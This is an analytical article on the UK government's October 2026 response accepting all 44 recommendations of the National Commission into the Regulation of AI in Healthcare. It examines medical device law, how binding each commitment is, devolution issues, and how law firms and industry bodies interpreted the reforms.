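# Legal and Industry Analysis of the UK Government's October 2026 Response on Healthcare AI Regulation

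## How the UK regulates AI in healthcare, and how the 44 recommendations came about

On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory group that had spent a year working out how the country should regulate AI in patient care. In November, law firms including Gowling WLG and Mills & Reeve told clients that the decision meant a shift to agile, proportionate regulation throughout a product's life.

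The acceptance came in a policy paper, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. A policy paper does not change the law, so a company that makes a diagnostic tool and a hospital that wants to buy one had the same legal duties on 7 October as on 5 October.

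### When software is a medical device

No UK statute deals specifically with healthcare AI. Most of the regulation comes from the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also govern pacemakers and hip implants. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and software can meet that definition without any hardware of its own. The MHRA treats AI the same way as other software in the guide to current law that accompanies its *Call for Evidence* (2025).

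Lawyers call this the intended purpose test, and they determine the purpose from the label, the instructions for use and the promotional material. The software's technique makes no difference, so a program that marks suspected strokes on brain scans is a device whether it uses a neural network or hand-written rules. An automated system that invites patients to screening appointments has no medical purpose, so device law does not cover it.

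This test does not fit some widely used products well. The MHRA cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named chatbots built on large language models as their most frequent source of health information. Yet a developer who offers a chatbot for general use and makes no medical claims for it will usually fall outside the Regulations. Ambient voice technology, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is harder to classify. Plain transcription resembles dictation, but a summary that selects what matters clinically can affect treatment. *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the government announcement that launched the Commission, gave these note-taking assistants as its example of a technology held back by regulatory uncertainty.

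### Risk classes and approved bodies

Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets before sale. General medical devices are class I (low risk), IIa or IIb (medium risk), or III (high risk). Tests on blood, tissue and other samples have separate categories. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements, with no outside check beforehand. For medium-risk and high-risk devices in Great Britain, an approved body, which is an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated, must review the clinical evidence, risk management, manufacturing and quality systems, labelling and instructions. The manufacturer then registers the device with the MHRA and may put it on the market.

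The MHRA decides whether to license a medicine, but it does not assess most devices before launch. It designates and supervises the approved bodies, keeps the register and acts against unsafe products.

Northern Ireland follows EU device law, which requires CE marking and, for devices above the lowest risk class, normally a certificate from an EU-recognised assessor. A manufacturer supplying hospitals in both Leeds and Belfast therefore has to meet EU rules even if it never sells in the EU.

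Whether device law applies to a product, and how strictly, depends on the purpose the manufacturer states for it. Two products built on the same AI model can fall into different classes, or one can fall outside device law altogether, because their manufacturers describe them differently. Clinicians may also use a tool beyond its stated purpose, and the MHRA included such use among the problems it wanted evidence on.

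### Which public body does what

The MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, regulates the product and its manufacturer. It does not decide whether the NHS should pay for the product or whether a particular hospital uses it well.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a technology is useful enough for the NHS. A NICE recommendation can lead to funding and wide use, but the technology must still comply with device law. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects organisations that provide care in England, so it looks at how hospitals and GP practices govern the AI they have bought. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates. Individual doctors, nurses and pharmacists also answer to their professional regulators.

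The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees uses of AI that amount to research, including all clinical trials of AI health technologies in the NHS, as Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, noted in *HRA supporting new National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The boundary between research and ordinary deployment is less settled. A hospital that collects performance data on a newly installed tool might be doing either, and the HRA reported in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it had pressed the Commission to clarify the distinction.

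NHS England sets many of the digital and clinical safety standards that NHS organisations apply when they buy software. Its future is the least certain of the five. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care, which requires an Act of Parliament. Anyone who relies on NHS England guidance, or holds a contract that refers to it, should check which body now maintains that guidance.

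### Why AI fits device law badly

An approved body examines a file about one version of a product, with evidence from the patients and settings in which the manufacturer tested it. This works well for a hip implant, since every implant of the same model should be the same. But manufacturers often change AI products by retraining the model, replacing a component or adding a function. Even an unchanged product can become more or less accurate if the data it receives differ from the data in the file. For example, another hospital may use a different make of scanner, serve older patients or record symptoms differently. Engineers call a gradual change in accuracy of this kind performance drift.

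The government gave much the same reason for setting up the Commission. *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* says that more factors affect the performance of an AI system over time and across patient groups than affect the performance of pills or hardware. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a member of the Commission, said in the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that generative AI systems behave differently in different circumstances and can evolve after deployment, so "we can't rely on a single point of approval". Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said in the same release that his company sees performance change once systems are in routine use. Newton's Tree's business is monitoring AI in NHS hospitals, so Shuaib has both direct knowledge and a commercial interest in more monitoring.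 Neither Lawrence nor Shuaib gave figures for how often performance changes or by how much.

Current law also applies after a product is sold. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to run a post-market surveillance system under a written plan, report and investigate serious incidents, and look for trends in less serious ones. But such a system can miss differences in performance between sites. If a tool misses more tumours at one hospital than at another, clinicians may never recognise an incident, and the manufacturer may have no access to the records that would reveal the difference.

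### The Commission and its members

The MHRA was already trying to adapt device law to software through its Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme, which it dates to 2023. The Commission, launched on 26 September 2025, had a wider remit that covered accountability, clinical practice and hospital governance as well as devices. It was independent and non-statutory, so it could advise but not make rules.

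Denniston, its chair, is a consultant ophthalmologist in Birmingham and heads a research centre on the regulation of AI and digital health. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The government named ten other core members at the launch, including Lawrence; Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that also served as the Commission's research partner; Richard Susskind, president of the Society for Computers and Law; and two Americans, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI and Barry Stein of the hospital group Hartford HealthCare. The launch announcement promised experts from companies like Google and Microsoft, but nobody on the core list worked at either. Industry took part through the working groups instead, with the trade association ABHI, for example, contributing to the one on technology.

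There were four such groups. Lawrence chaired the technology group and Hughes the group on health systems. Cathie Sudlow of the University of Edinburgh led work with the devolved governments, and Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chaired a group of central government departments. The description "independent" needs some qualification, because the MHRA, which would receive the advice, had set up the Commission, provided its secretariat and put its own chief executive in charge of one of the groups. This arrangement probably made the recommendations easier to accept, but it also gives less reason to treat the government's acceptance of all 44 as a detached judgement of outside criticism.

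The core group first met on 15 October 2025 and planned to meet monthly until May 2026, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*. The call for evidence opened on 18 December 2025 and closed on 2 February 2026. In March and April, the Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. In June, the MHRA published the results in a summary of the call for evidence and in its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*. Mills & Reeve's *Unlocking safe AI adoption in healthcare* (2026), which appeared the same month, was written by a lawyer who had taken part in the stakeholder engagement.

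### The call for evidence

Anyone in the UK or abroad could respond, and every question was optional. Multiple-choice questions covered how much the framework needed to change, whether it was sufficient in five named areas, how it affected innovation, and whether liability law was adequate. Other questions allowed free-text answers of up to 500 words on topics such as faster access and surveillance after launch.

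The MHRA (2026) counted 761 responses. Of the 749 respondents who stated their capacity, 511 (68%) replied as individuals and 238 (32%) for organisations. Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individuals. Most of the organisations (62%) did not develop a healthcare AI product, while 16% had one on the market and 21% were working towards one.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that the current framework is sufficient for safety and performance. Commentators quote this figure most, and often shorten it to say that 73% found the framework inadequate, which is broader than what respondents answered. Respondents judged other areas separately. On transparency, 71% found the framework insufficient. On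 data governance and privacy, 82% of patients and the public found it insufficient, whereas 48% of industry respondents considered it sufficient and 37% did not.

Despite their dissatisfaction, 54% to 59% of respondents in most groups wanted "significant reform" short of a complete overhaul. Patients and the public were almost evenly divided, with 34% wanting significant reform and 35% an overhaul.

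The critics also wanted different reforms. Asked about innovation, 77% of patients and the public called the present framework somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it somewhat or too restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards loose (52% against 37%) and healthcare providers towards restrictive (48% against 38%). A lawyer or trade body that cites the call for evidence as support for lighter or stricter regulation is therefore citing the views of only some respondents. On liability, most respondents in every main group also saw gaps or worse, though they disagreed about how serious these were.

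The respondents were self-selected, which limits what can be inferred from the percentages. People who answer a regulator's consultation over Christmas are likely to hold stronger views than those who do not, and to know more about the subject or have more at stake. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of opinion among the British public, doctors or the industry. It also depends on how many people from each group responded. In the patient and public group, 81% found the safety and performance standards insufficient, so more responses from that group would have raised the total. Each response counted once, whether it came from a single patient or a medical royal college with thousands of members.

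An answer of "not sufficient" is also ambiguous, because some respondents may have been dissatisfied about a lack of rules that in fact already exist. The MHRA found that some healthcare professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected problem with a medicine, already covers medical devices. Better guidance would address this kind of dissatisfaction without any change in the law.

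A self-selected sample is more useful for finding out which problems people see and where groups with a stake in the outcome unexpectedly agree. In every main group, including industry, at least 58% disagreed that the safety and performance standards are sufficient. Manufacturers would bear much of the cost of higher standards, so industry's agreement with the other groups carries some weight, although the MHRA's industry category also included trade associations and the bodies that assess devices for a fee. Only 5% of industry respondents strongly disagreed that the standards are sufficient, compared with 46% of patients and the public.

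The Commission had better evidence of general public opinion from a nationally representative Ipsos poll and from the workshops. Workshop participants ranked accuracy first, regarded human oversight as a critical condition and wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk. Denniston and Hughes wrote in their foreword to the June findings that people's views grew more nuanced when they could discuss real examples and trade-offs, which a web form does not allow.

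### The report of September 2026

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It reported gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its central conclusion, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), was that regulation and assurance must become more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide. The 44 recommendations fall into three chapters.

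- **Proportionate lifecycle regulation** concerns the device itself, with demands that rise with risk and oversight that runs from the first supervised use, through a proposed staged authorisation, to the end of the product's working life.
- **System-wide responsibility and safe management** concerns the people and organisations around the device, and how manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators should divide the work of keeping it safe.
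- **Trust, transparency and predictability** concerns what patients and users learn about the AI in their care and, as HTN reported, how innovators can get early and predictable contact with regulators.

Much of this is outside a device regulator's control. The MHRA can change what it expects of manufacturers, but it cannot give a hospital the staff to monitor a tool. Dixon, a member of the Commission, said at the launch that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to deploy and monitor AI safely. The government responded 26 days later.

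## What the government accepted, and what acceptance commits it to

The response is 42 pages long, an average of less than a page for each of the 44 recommendations. In it, the government accepts every recommendation, sets initial delivery priorities, and gives initial next steps for all 44, according to the web page for the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). By spring 2027 the government is to publish a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation, followed by regular progress updates, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), a charity's version of the official press release. A company or hospital can look up the first step on a recommendation that affects it, but may have to wait for the roadmap to learn who will finish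 the work and when.

Accepting a recommendation commits the government to no more than the Commission asked for, so it helps to read the response beside the MHRA's list of recommendations in Annex A of the Commission's report. Sometimes the Commission asked for little. For example, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, on redress for patients, the Commission recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care convene healthcare organisations to work on the problem, which the department could do by holding meetings. Elsewhere the Commission asked for changes to the legal definition of a medical device. These would take years, so a "next step" there is a small part of the work.

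On the same day, the MHRA published short explainers of what it says the recommendations "could mean in practice" for patients, healthcare professionals, providers and industry. They are useful summaries of the Commission's ideas but poor evidence of what the government will do. A supplier should not quote the industry explainer to a customer as a statement of what the law requires.

### First steps and dates

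The government attached dates to four steps.

- **6 October 2026:** the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, which will concentrate on monitoring devices after launch, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).
- **By December 2026:** the MHRA is to issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices as they adapt and improve.
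- **2027:** the MHRA is to consult on how to qualify and classify AI devices, which was the Commission's first recommendation. Qualification means deciding whether a product is a medical device at all, and classification means deciding its risk class.
- **By spring 2027:** the government is to publish the full roadmap.

Two of these dates are imprecise. The December document will be a draft, and the MHRA has given no date for the final version. On classification, Patient Safety Learning reports that the MHRA will "begin next year by consulting", which could mean a consultation in January or one that opens at any point in 2027. A manufacturer planning a response should ask the MHRA which is meant.

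Other commitments have no date. The government will explore staged authorisation, which would let hospitals use promising tools earlier, under close supervision, while the manufacturer gathers more evidence. It will also work with partners to involve patients more in decisions, improve routes to redress and share the benefits of AI fairly, including with underserved communities (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

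The MHRA can start every dated step except the roadmap by itself. Most of the undated steps also need hospitals, the Department of Health and Social Care or the devolved governments to act. Device regulation will therefore probably change well before the way the NHS manages devices, although the Commission treated the two as parts of one system.

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said that the government was setting out "a clear plan and oversight structure" for delivery. The announcement gave less detail about funding, and Robinson's list of the headline commitments includes several dates but no budget. The lack of a budget matters little for guidance, which MHRA staff can write as part of their ordinary work, but it matters a good deal for anything that requires hospitals to hire people or buy monitoring software.

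The Airlock was the first of the steps to begin. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, called the Airlock's choice of problems "an early sign of that shift in practice", according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The shift is still at an early stage, since the Airlock is an existing programme entering its third phase, and the companies that join it will help the MHRA write future guidance. It creates no new duties for companies outside it.

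### What each recommendation needs in law

Some of the 44 recommendations need only a document from the MHRA, while others need a vote in Parliament. The table sorts the main ones by the instrument each would probably require. The sorting is approximate because ministers can sometimes choose between instruments, and some recommendations may need more than one.

| Instrument | Examples from the Commission | Who would act | Date announced |
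|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA guidance | Managing changes to devices; educational resources on the regulatory process; early contact with regulators | MHRA | Draft on changes by December 2026 |
| Standards | Regular performance reporting; clear information for users of a device | MHRA, standards bodies, NHS bodies that set standards | None |
| Secondary legislation | Qualification and classification (recommendation 1); a new definition of a medical device; staged authorisation; fines | Health ministers, after consultation | Consultation on recommendation 1 in 2027 |
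| Act of Parliament | Any enforcement power that existing Acts do not allow | Ministers and Parliament | None |
| Action by the NHS and health departments | AI readiness toolbox; contracts that divide responsibilities; work on redress | Department of Health and Social Care, devolved health departments, providers | None |

**Guidance** is the quickest, because the MHRA can publish or revise it without asking Parliament. The MHRA uses it to explain how it reads the existing law. For example, HTN reports that the MHRA recently confirmed that some ambient voice products fall outside device regulation under the current framework, if the manufacturer intends them solely for tasks such as transcribing, summarising or drafting letters for a clinician to review. That settled a practical question for many suppliers without changing the law. But the MHRA can only interpret the law's definition of a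 medical device. If ministers adopt the Commission's proposal to update that definition, the answer for the same product could change.

**Standards** are technical documents that describe how to do something, such as test software or report its performance. They are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a standard designated under the device regulations, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. An NHS buyer can also make a standard compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into the contract. A recommendation that leads to a standard may therefore affect a company through its customers before the regulator gets involved.

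**Secondary legislation** means regulations that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets them amend the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in this way, after a consultation and usually with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. At least part of Recommendation 1 falls into this category. The Commission found that manufacturers declare many AI devices to be class I and so sell them without an outside check. According to HTN, the Commission thought some of these devices may need more oversight. The MHRA can use guidance to clarify how the existing classes apply, but ministers would have to amend the Regulations to create new ones.

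The consultation promised for 2027 is thus an early stage of a long process. The MHRA consulted on stronger post-market surveillance in autumn 2021, and the new rules took effect in June 2025. Changes to classification might come faster, since the government has already drafted new rules on what manufacturers must do before sale. Even so, a company with a self-declared class I product should plan for the present classes to apply for some years, and for the possibility that it will eventually need an approved body.

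Few of the recommendations seem to need an Act of Parliament. Stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA are the most likely to need one, but the 2021 Act already provides for some civil penalties, so whether new legislation is needed depends on how far ministers want to go. A statutory compensation scheme for patients harmed by AI would need an Act, but the Commission did not ask for such a scheme.

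**Action by the NHS** needs staff and money but no legislation. The Commission wanted health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox that hospitals could use to assess whether they have the governance and risk controls needed for a particular product. Hospitals that shared their methods would get access to a collection of other hospitals' practice. The Commission also wanted contracts between manufacturers and providers to state which risk controls each side will operate, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a tool is in use. A hospital can start including these terms at its next contract renewal, without waiting for the government.

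### Testing a commitment

A minister who accepts a recommendation in a policy paper takes on a political obligation. Members of Parliament can use the promised updates to question progress, but a later minister can drop the policy without breaking any law. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a promise, but only if it is clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification. An undertaking to "explore" something would not meet that standard.

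Four questions help to show how much weight a particular commitment can bear. Who must act? By what instrument? By when? With what money?

The MHRA must produce the draft guidance on changes to devices, and it can do so under its present powers. It has given a date of December 2026, and the cost is small enough for an ordinary budget. A manufacturer can therefore reasonably assign someone to read the draft and comment on it, but should not redesign its update process around a draft. According to HTN, the Commission said that the current framework does not make it easy to keep AI models up to date, and asked the MHRA for clear mechanisms for authorising changes in advance. Even the final guidance can only explain how existing rules apply to planned changes. If the Regulations themselves require a step that gets in the way, only ministers can remove it.

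The government's commitment to staged authorisation is weak. It has said it will explore the idea, but has given no date and published no funding figure. The legal instrument is also uncertain. Existing law allows patients to receive a device that has not completed the normal assessment only in narrow circumstances, such as a clinical investigation, so a general route would probably need new regulations. Responsibility is divided too. The Commission proposed that manufacturers use the route in partnership with providers that can demonstrate enough AI readiness. The obvious way to demonstrate it is the readiness toolbox, which health departments have yet to write, so the MHRA could finish its own part of the work and still have few hospitals in which to use the route. A start-up that tells investors it will reach NHS patients early through staged authorisation is relying on at least two public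 bodies to create a policy that does not yet exist.

The verb in the government's response is often the quickest guide to what it has committed to. The Commission recommended a staged authorisation pathway, and the government accepted this by promising to "explore" one. It could explore the pathway, find it too expensive or too risky, and stop without breaking that promise. The commitment to "consult" on classification is firmer, because a consultation is a definite event and the government must consider the answers with an open mind, but ministers could still keep the present classes.

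As Robinson describes it, the government undertook to work with others on improving routes to redress. The phrase "working with partners" does not specify which partner has to do what. In a LinkedIn post that Robinson quotes, Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, described the commitment more strongly, welcoming it as one to "ensure there are clear routes to redress when things go wrong". As Patient Safety Commissioner, Hughes is well placed to press for this stronger version, but a patient's lawyer could not rely on it today.

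The headline promise is the vaguest. In the press release, the government promised to develop a "world-leading agile approach" to regulating AI devices (quoted in Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*). The promise names no actor, instrument or deadline, so nobody could show that the government had failed to keep it.

### The four nations

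The MHRA says the government will take "a coordinated, UK-wide approach to implementation". The UK government can directly implement only some of the recommendations across the whole UK, because Westminster makes device law but the devolved governments run the health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

A single set of MHRA guidance and regulations on devices can cover England, Scotland and Wales, but not Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law. If ministers change the British definition of a medical device, the EU definition will still apply in Northern Ireland, so the same software could be regulated as a device there but not in Great Britain. A new British route such as staged authorisation would raise the same difficulty. A manufacturer that sells throughout the UK should ask whether each reform reduces its work or merely adds a second set of rules.

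UK ministers have to persuade the devolved health services to act. They cannot instruct a Scottish health board to complete a readiness assessment or use a particular contract. The Commission's wording allowed for this. It asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together organisations "from England and the devolved authorities" on redress, and it assigned the readiness toolbox jointly to the department and the other health departments, as HTN reports. The systems they would have to coordinate already differ. Wales, for instance, has its own redress scheme for lower-value claims against the NHS.

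Suppliers need to know whether the four health departments will produce one toolbox or four. A single toolbox would let a company prepare one set of evidence for every NHS customer. Four would create the kind of duplication that firms selling to the NHS already complain about, and smaller companies might decide to sell only in England. The roadmap should settle this if it names a lead body for each nation, but not if it names "the health system" as the responsible party.

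### The 2025 response to the Regulatory Horizons Council

The government has accepted recommendations on this subject before. In November 2022, the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises ministers on regulating new technology, published a report on AI medical devices with 15 recommendations. Ministers replied to the Council more than two years later, on 10 March 2025, in a letter titled *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (UK government, 2025).

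The news coverage was much like that of October 2026. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported in its headline that the government had accepted the whole list. On funding, however, the government accepted only "in principle", which usually means that ministers agree with the aim but have not committed to paying for it. Regulatory capacity was one of the Council's subjects, and a regulator short of specialist staff will be slow to carry out the rest of such a list.

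With the letter came a promise from Baroness Merron, then the minister for patient safety, that officials would talk to the Council "with a view to formally commission a review" of generative AI in healthcare, HTN reported. This committed officials only to discussing a possible review. Six months later the MHRA set up the National Commission, which considered generative AI as part of a much wider remit.

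Some law and practice has changed since March 2025. Stronger surveillance duties for manufacturers took effect that June, but they did not result from the acceptance, because ministers had made those regulations in 2024, before they answered the Council. The AI Airlock has entered a third phase. The new rules on what manufacturers must do before sale are still in draft. In September 2026, the Commission reported that the framework still made it hard for manufacturers to update their models.

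One earlier case is a weak basis for prediction, and the 2026 response is better in some respects. It came within a month, it has dated first steps, and the government has promised a public roadmap for measuring progress. Tallon said that the government was accepting the recommendations "in full", without the qualifier "in principle". But if a recommendation does not mention money, the government can accept it in full without spending any. The roadmap entries to read first will be those on the readiness toolbox and hospital monitoring, because these measures will cost the most and the NHS cannot carry them out with guidance alone.

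## What Gowling WLG, Mills & Reeve and industry bodies said

In November 2026, Gowling WLG, an international law firm, and Mills & Reeve, a UK firm that acts for NHS bodies and companies, gave clients much the same reading of the response, that the UK was moving to agile, proportionate regulation across a product's whole life. Everything else attributed to the two firms here, including their advice to particular kinds of client, comes from articles they published before October. Those articles show how the firms reason, but they are not advice on the response itself.

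Most of the wording in the November message comes from official sources. In its press release, the government promised an "agile" approach. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, described building "a more proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" in *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government release about a US medical technology conference. When a law firm uses the same words, it is repeating the regulator's description, so a client should not treat this as a second opinion.

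The lawyers' phrase also leaves out "system-wide", which refers to the work of hospitals, professionals and health departments. According to the MHRA's summary, the Commission concluded that regulation must become more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide, but the November message replaces "system-wide" with "agile". A device company that reads only the message could miss the changes the Commission wants the company's customers to make.

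### Gowling WLG's article on the call for evidence

Gina Bicknell, a partner who co-leads Gowling WLG's UK life sciences and healthcare team, set out the firm's view in an article in summer 2026, after the June findings and before the Commission made its recommendations. The article is for AI developers, medtech companies, digital health businesses and investors, and presents early preparation as a way to get ahead of competitors.

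In the summer, Bicknell was already describing a move towards a "more agile, proportionate and evidence-based approach", with oversight throughout a product's life. Bicknell inferred that direction from the answers to the call for evidence, and by November ministers had accepted recommendations in line with it. The forecast was good, but because the firm's November view was close to its summer one, clients could learn little from the November message about what the response added, such as the dated first steps.

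Bicknell wrote that the June findings suggested adaptation and that a "complete overhaul" was unnecessary. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gave the headline of the same findings as "Significant reform is needed but not a complete overhaul", which is closer to what most groups of respondents had asked for. A manufacturer that plans for adaptation may budget for new paperwork, and then find that reclassification requires it to commission clinical evidence and pay an approved body.

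Bicknell's article also describes the MHRA as making recommendations to the Commission, when in fact the Commission advised the MHRA. The error does not affect the article's advice, but the passage would need correcting before being used in a board paper.

### Mills & Reeve's posts of January and June

In January, Mills & Reeve's *Help shape AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) introduced the call for evidence to clients and described it as concerned with AI used in medical devices, including AI that is a device in its own right. By 22 June, when Mills & Reeve commented on the findings, the firm was describing something broader. It said that the evidence pointed to a regulatory model with five features:

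- ongoing monitoring through the product's life instead of a single approval
- closer scrutiny of higher-risk uses
- a clear and consistent division of responsibility and liability among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and professionals
- human oversight and clinical judgement
- transparency, both about the AI system and about the regulatory and procurement processes that manufacturers have to follow.

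The first two features reappear in the November message. The word "agile" does not appear in the June post, so the firm started using it after the government had. The other three features are mostly about relations between manufacturers, hospitals and patients, and a client of Mills & Reeve would benefit from considering all five.

The June post also complains, from the firm's own experience, that current systems hold back useful innovations with "little apparent link to real risk profiles". It quotes a healthcare professional who told the Commission that the route into the NHS "feels too restrictive", although more of the healthcare professionals who responded had called the framework too loose than too restrictive.

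The complaint may still be right about particular products. A firm that helps companies through the system sees the delays directly but sees fewer of the products that got through too easily, which may include the self-declared class I devices that concerned the Commission. If the level of scrutiny does not match the risk, correcting that will mean less work for some manufacturers and more for others.

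### Advice to each kind of client

The two firms' earlier articles contain more description than instruction. The practical points are set out below by type of client.

| Client | Gowling WLG, summer 2026 | Mills & Reeve, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medtech companies and AI developers | Build governance, evidence-gathering and monitoring now; use sandboxes to test assumptions with regulators | Watch the draft rules on what manufacturers must do before sale, because AI-specific changes will have to fit with them |
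| Medicines companies | Consider the MHRA's new sandbox for AI in medicines development | Expect pressure for new ways to gain access to patient data, under clear governance |
| Investors | Treat preparation for the new framework as a priority | No separate advice |
| Hospitals and other providers | Use the guidance notes and templates in the NHS's AI knowledge repository | Expect a need for staff training and better AI literacy, and clearer rules on who is responsible for what |

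Gowling WLG's advice to build monitoring early is sound because better monitoring helps manufacturers comply with surveillance duties already in force. The promised advantage over competitors is more speculative, because nobody has yet specified what data manufacturers will have to report under the new framework. A company that builds an elaborate reporting system in 2026 may have to rebuild it.

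Mills & Reeve's point about the draft rules is the more specific of the two. Those rules include provisions on predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance the changes a manufacturer may make to a device and how it will test each one. Manufacturers can already read these draft clauses, whereas the government has so far accepted the Commission's proposals on the subject only as policy.

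### "Agile"

The word can describe a regulator that revises its rules quickly or rules that let a company change its product quickly, and commentators seldom distinguish between the two.

The recommendation that the MHRA provide clear mechanisms to authorise changes in advance best supports the second meaning. A manufacturer could then retrain a model every few months within agreed limits, without a fresh assessment each time. The draft guidance due in December 2026 is the government's first step towards this.

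For the first meaning, the main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision and the regulator learns which of its rules cause trouble. Bicknell listed several, including the AI Airlock, one for medicines development announced in June, and one that the MHRA runs in London with NHS England and the capital's health innovation networks. The October release about AdvaMed also mentions partnerships with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust. Bicknell argues that AI policy too often consists of "overarching principles", while a sandbox shows what works in operation. That is a fair point, but most manufacturers will never take part in a sandbox and will benefit only when the MHRA turns what it has learned into guidance or ministers turn it into law.

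Bicknell went further than the government in two places. One was a comparison with the EU and its AI Act, where Bicknell wrote that the British approach can keep pace with technology "without waiting for lengthy legislative reform". This is true of MHRA guidance, but ministers can change the definition of a medical device or the risk classes only by amending the Regulations.

Bicknell also expected the UK to move towards principles-based regulation, with less emphasis on measurable results and more on the values that should guide decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Bicknell's own impatience with overarching principles, or with the Commission's recommendation of regular performance reporting, which requires someone to decide which results to measure. A manufacturer would find it easier to show that a tool detects a given share of fractures than that it respects a value, so this is one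 of the predictions to be most careful with when planning.

Quick revision also burdens manufacturers, who must check their files against the new version each time the MHRA changes its guidance. This takes up a larger share of a ten-person company's time than of a multinational's. The Commission asked for "predictable mechanisms" for early contact with regulators, HTN reported, and Mills & Reeve listed clarity and consistency among its five features, though in connection with liability. The government could reduce the conflict between speed and predictability by revising guidance on a published timetable, and companies may want to ask for one when they comment on the December draft.

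The MHRA's 2030 Strategy, a separate document also published in October, sets the ambition of a global standard for "safe and agile regulation" of medical technology and AI by 2030. It includes wider use of reliance, which means the MHRA would accept some of the work of trusted foreign regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration. For a company that already sells in the United States, reliance might save more time than any of the 44 recommendations. But a client note that presents reliance as part of the government's response is inaccurate, because it belongs to the strategy.

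### "Proportionate"

Everyone who commented favoured proportionate regulation, in which requirements rise with risk. People can agree on this and still disagree about whether requirements in general are now too high or too low, which was the point on which industry and patients differed most in the call for evidence.

techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, gave the industry version in most detail. The association responded to the call for evidence itself, and techUK (2026) describes recommendations on risk-based regulation, classification, liability, surveillance after launch, and coordination between regulators and the NHS. Commenting on the June findings, techUK recalled that it had asked for "a pragmatic calibration of regulation by risk and use", with two paths, one of them a fast track for low-risk products. It reported that six of the Commission's ten key findings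 matched positions it had put forward.

techUK presented the comparison as a test of its impact. It cannot show that, because other groups had asked for several of the same things. It also compares techUK's submission with the findings of June, and so shows nothing about what ministers accepted in October. The commitments the government announced do not include a fast track for low-risk products. Staged authorisation might look like one, but for a simple low-risk tool its supervision and continued evidence-gathering could be more work than the self-declaration that manufacturers make today.

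Browne Jacobson's summary of the June findings pairs proportionate regulation with stronger requirements for clinical evidence. The Commission's September recommendations would also make regulation stricter for some products. They include closer attention to classification and, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, enhanced enforcement powers for cases where an AI system falls short of the standards patients expect.

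A lawyer can accurately tell manufacturers that regulation is becoming "more proportionate", but each manufacturer still has to work out whether its own product would face more or less scrutiny. A company that sells an app for sorting skin lesions by urgency, and has declared it to be class I, would probably face more, because a wrong answer could delay a cancer diagnosis. A company whose software only formats reports for a clinician to check has better reason to hope for lighter treatment. Neither will know before the 2027 consultation on classification.

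The Commission also proposed a proportionate approach to telling patients when the NHS uses AI in their care. For example, a hospital might explain in person that an AI system helped to read a scan, but mention a scheduling tool only in a general notice. "Proportionate" here refers to how much patients are told, although companies tend to read the word as a promise about their own paperwork.

### "Lifecycle-based"

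This term has the firmest backing. The first of the Commission's three chapters covers it, and all the law firms that commented on the June findings highlighted it. Burges Salmon's *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now* listed "a proportionate, lifecycle-based approach" first among the ten findings. Browne Jacobson gave the usual reason, that a framework built for static devices does not suit AI that changes.

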